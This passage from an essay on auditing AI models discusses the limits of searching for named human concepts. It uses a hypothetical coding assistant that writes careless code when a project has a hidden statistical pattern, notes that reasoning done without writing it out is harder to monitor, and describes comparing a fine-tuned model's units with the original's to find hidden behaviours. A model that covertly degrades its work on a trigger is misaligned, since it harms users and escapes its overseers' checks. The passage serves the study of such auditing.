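Named concepts may fall short in the second of those tasks, because a harm can be easy to define even when its internal cause is not. Suppose a coding assistant writes careless code whenever a project has a statistical pattern that no programmer has noticed. Careless code is a human concept that a reviewer can recognise. But an auditor who searched for an intention to sabotage the project would find nothing, because the assistant has none. A probe for careless code might catch each case as it happened, but the auditor still couldn't say which projects were at risk until she had found the pattern.

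Lindsey also gives a reason to expect human words to become a less reliable guide. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors can read it. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Unwritten reasoning may still use familiar concepts, but auditors have to rely more on activations to study it, and the concepts in activations aren't guaranteed to be human ones.

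Auditors can rely less on names by looking for what has changed in a model. Shone and Dunlap compared each unit in a model that had received extra training with the same unit in the original, and this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. If the coding assistant had become careless during its extra training, such a comparison might identify the unit that responds to the texture before anyone had a word for it. The auditor could then collect projects that activate the unit and read the code the assistant writes for them. The comparison would not help if the original model was already careless in the same way.
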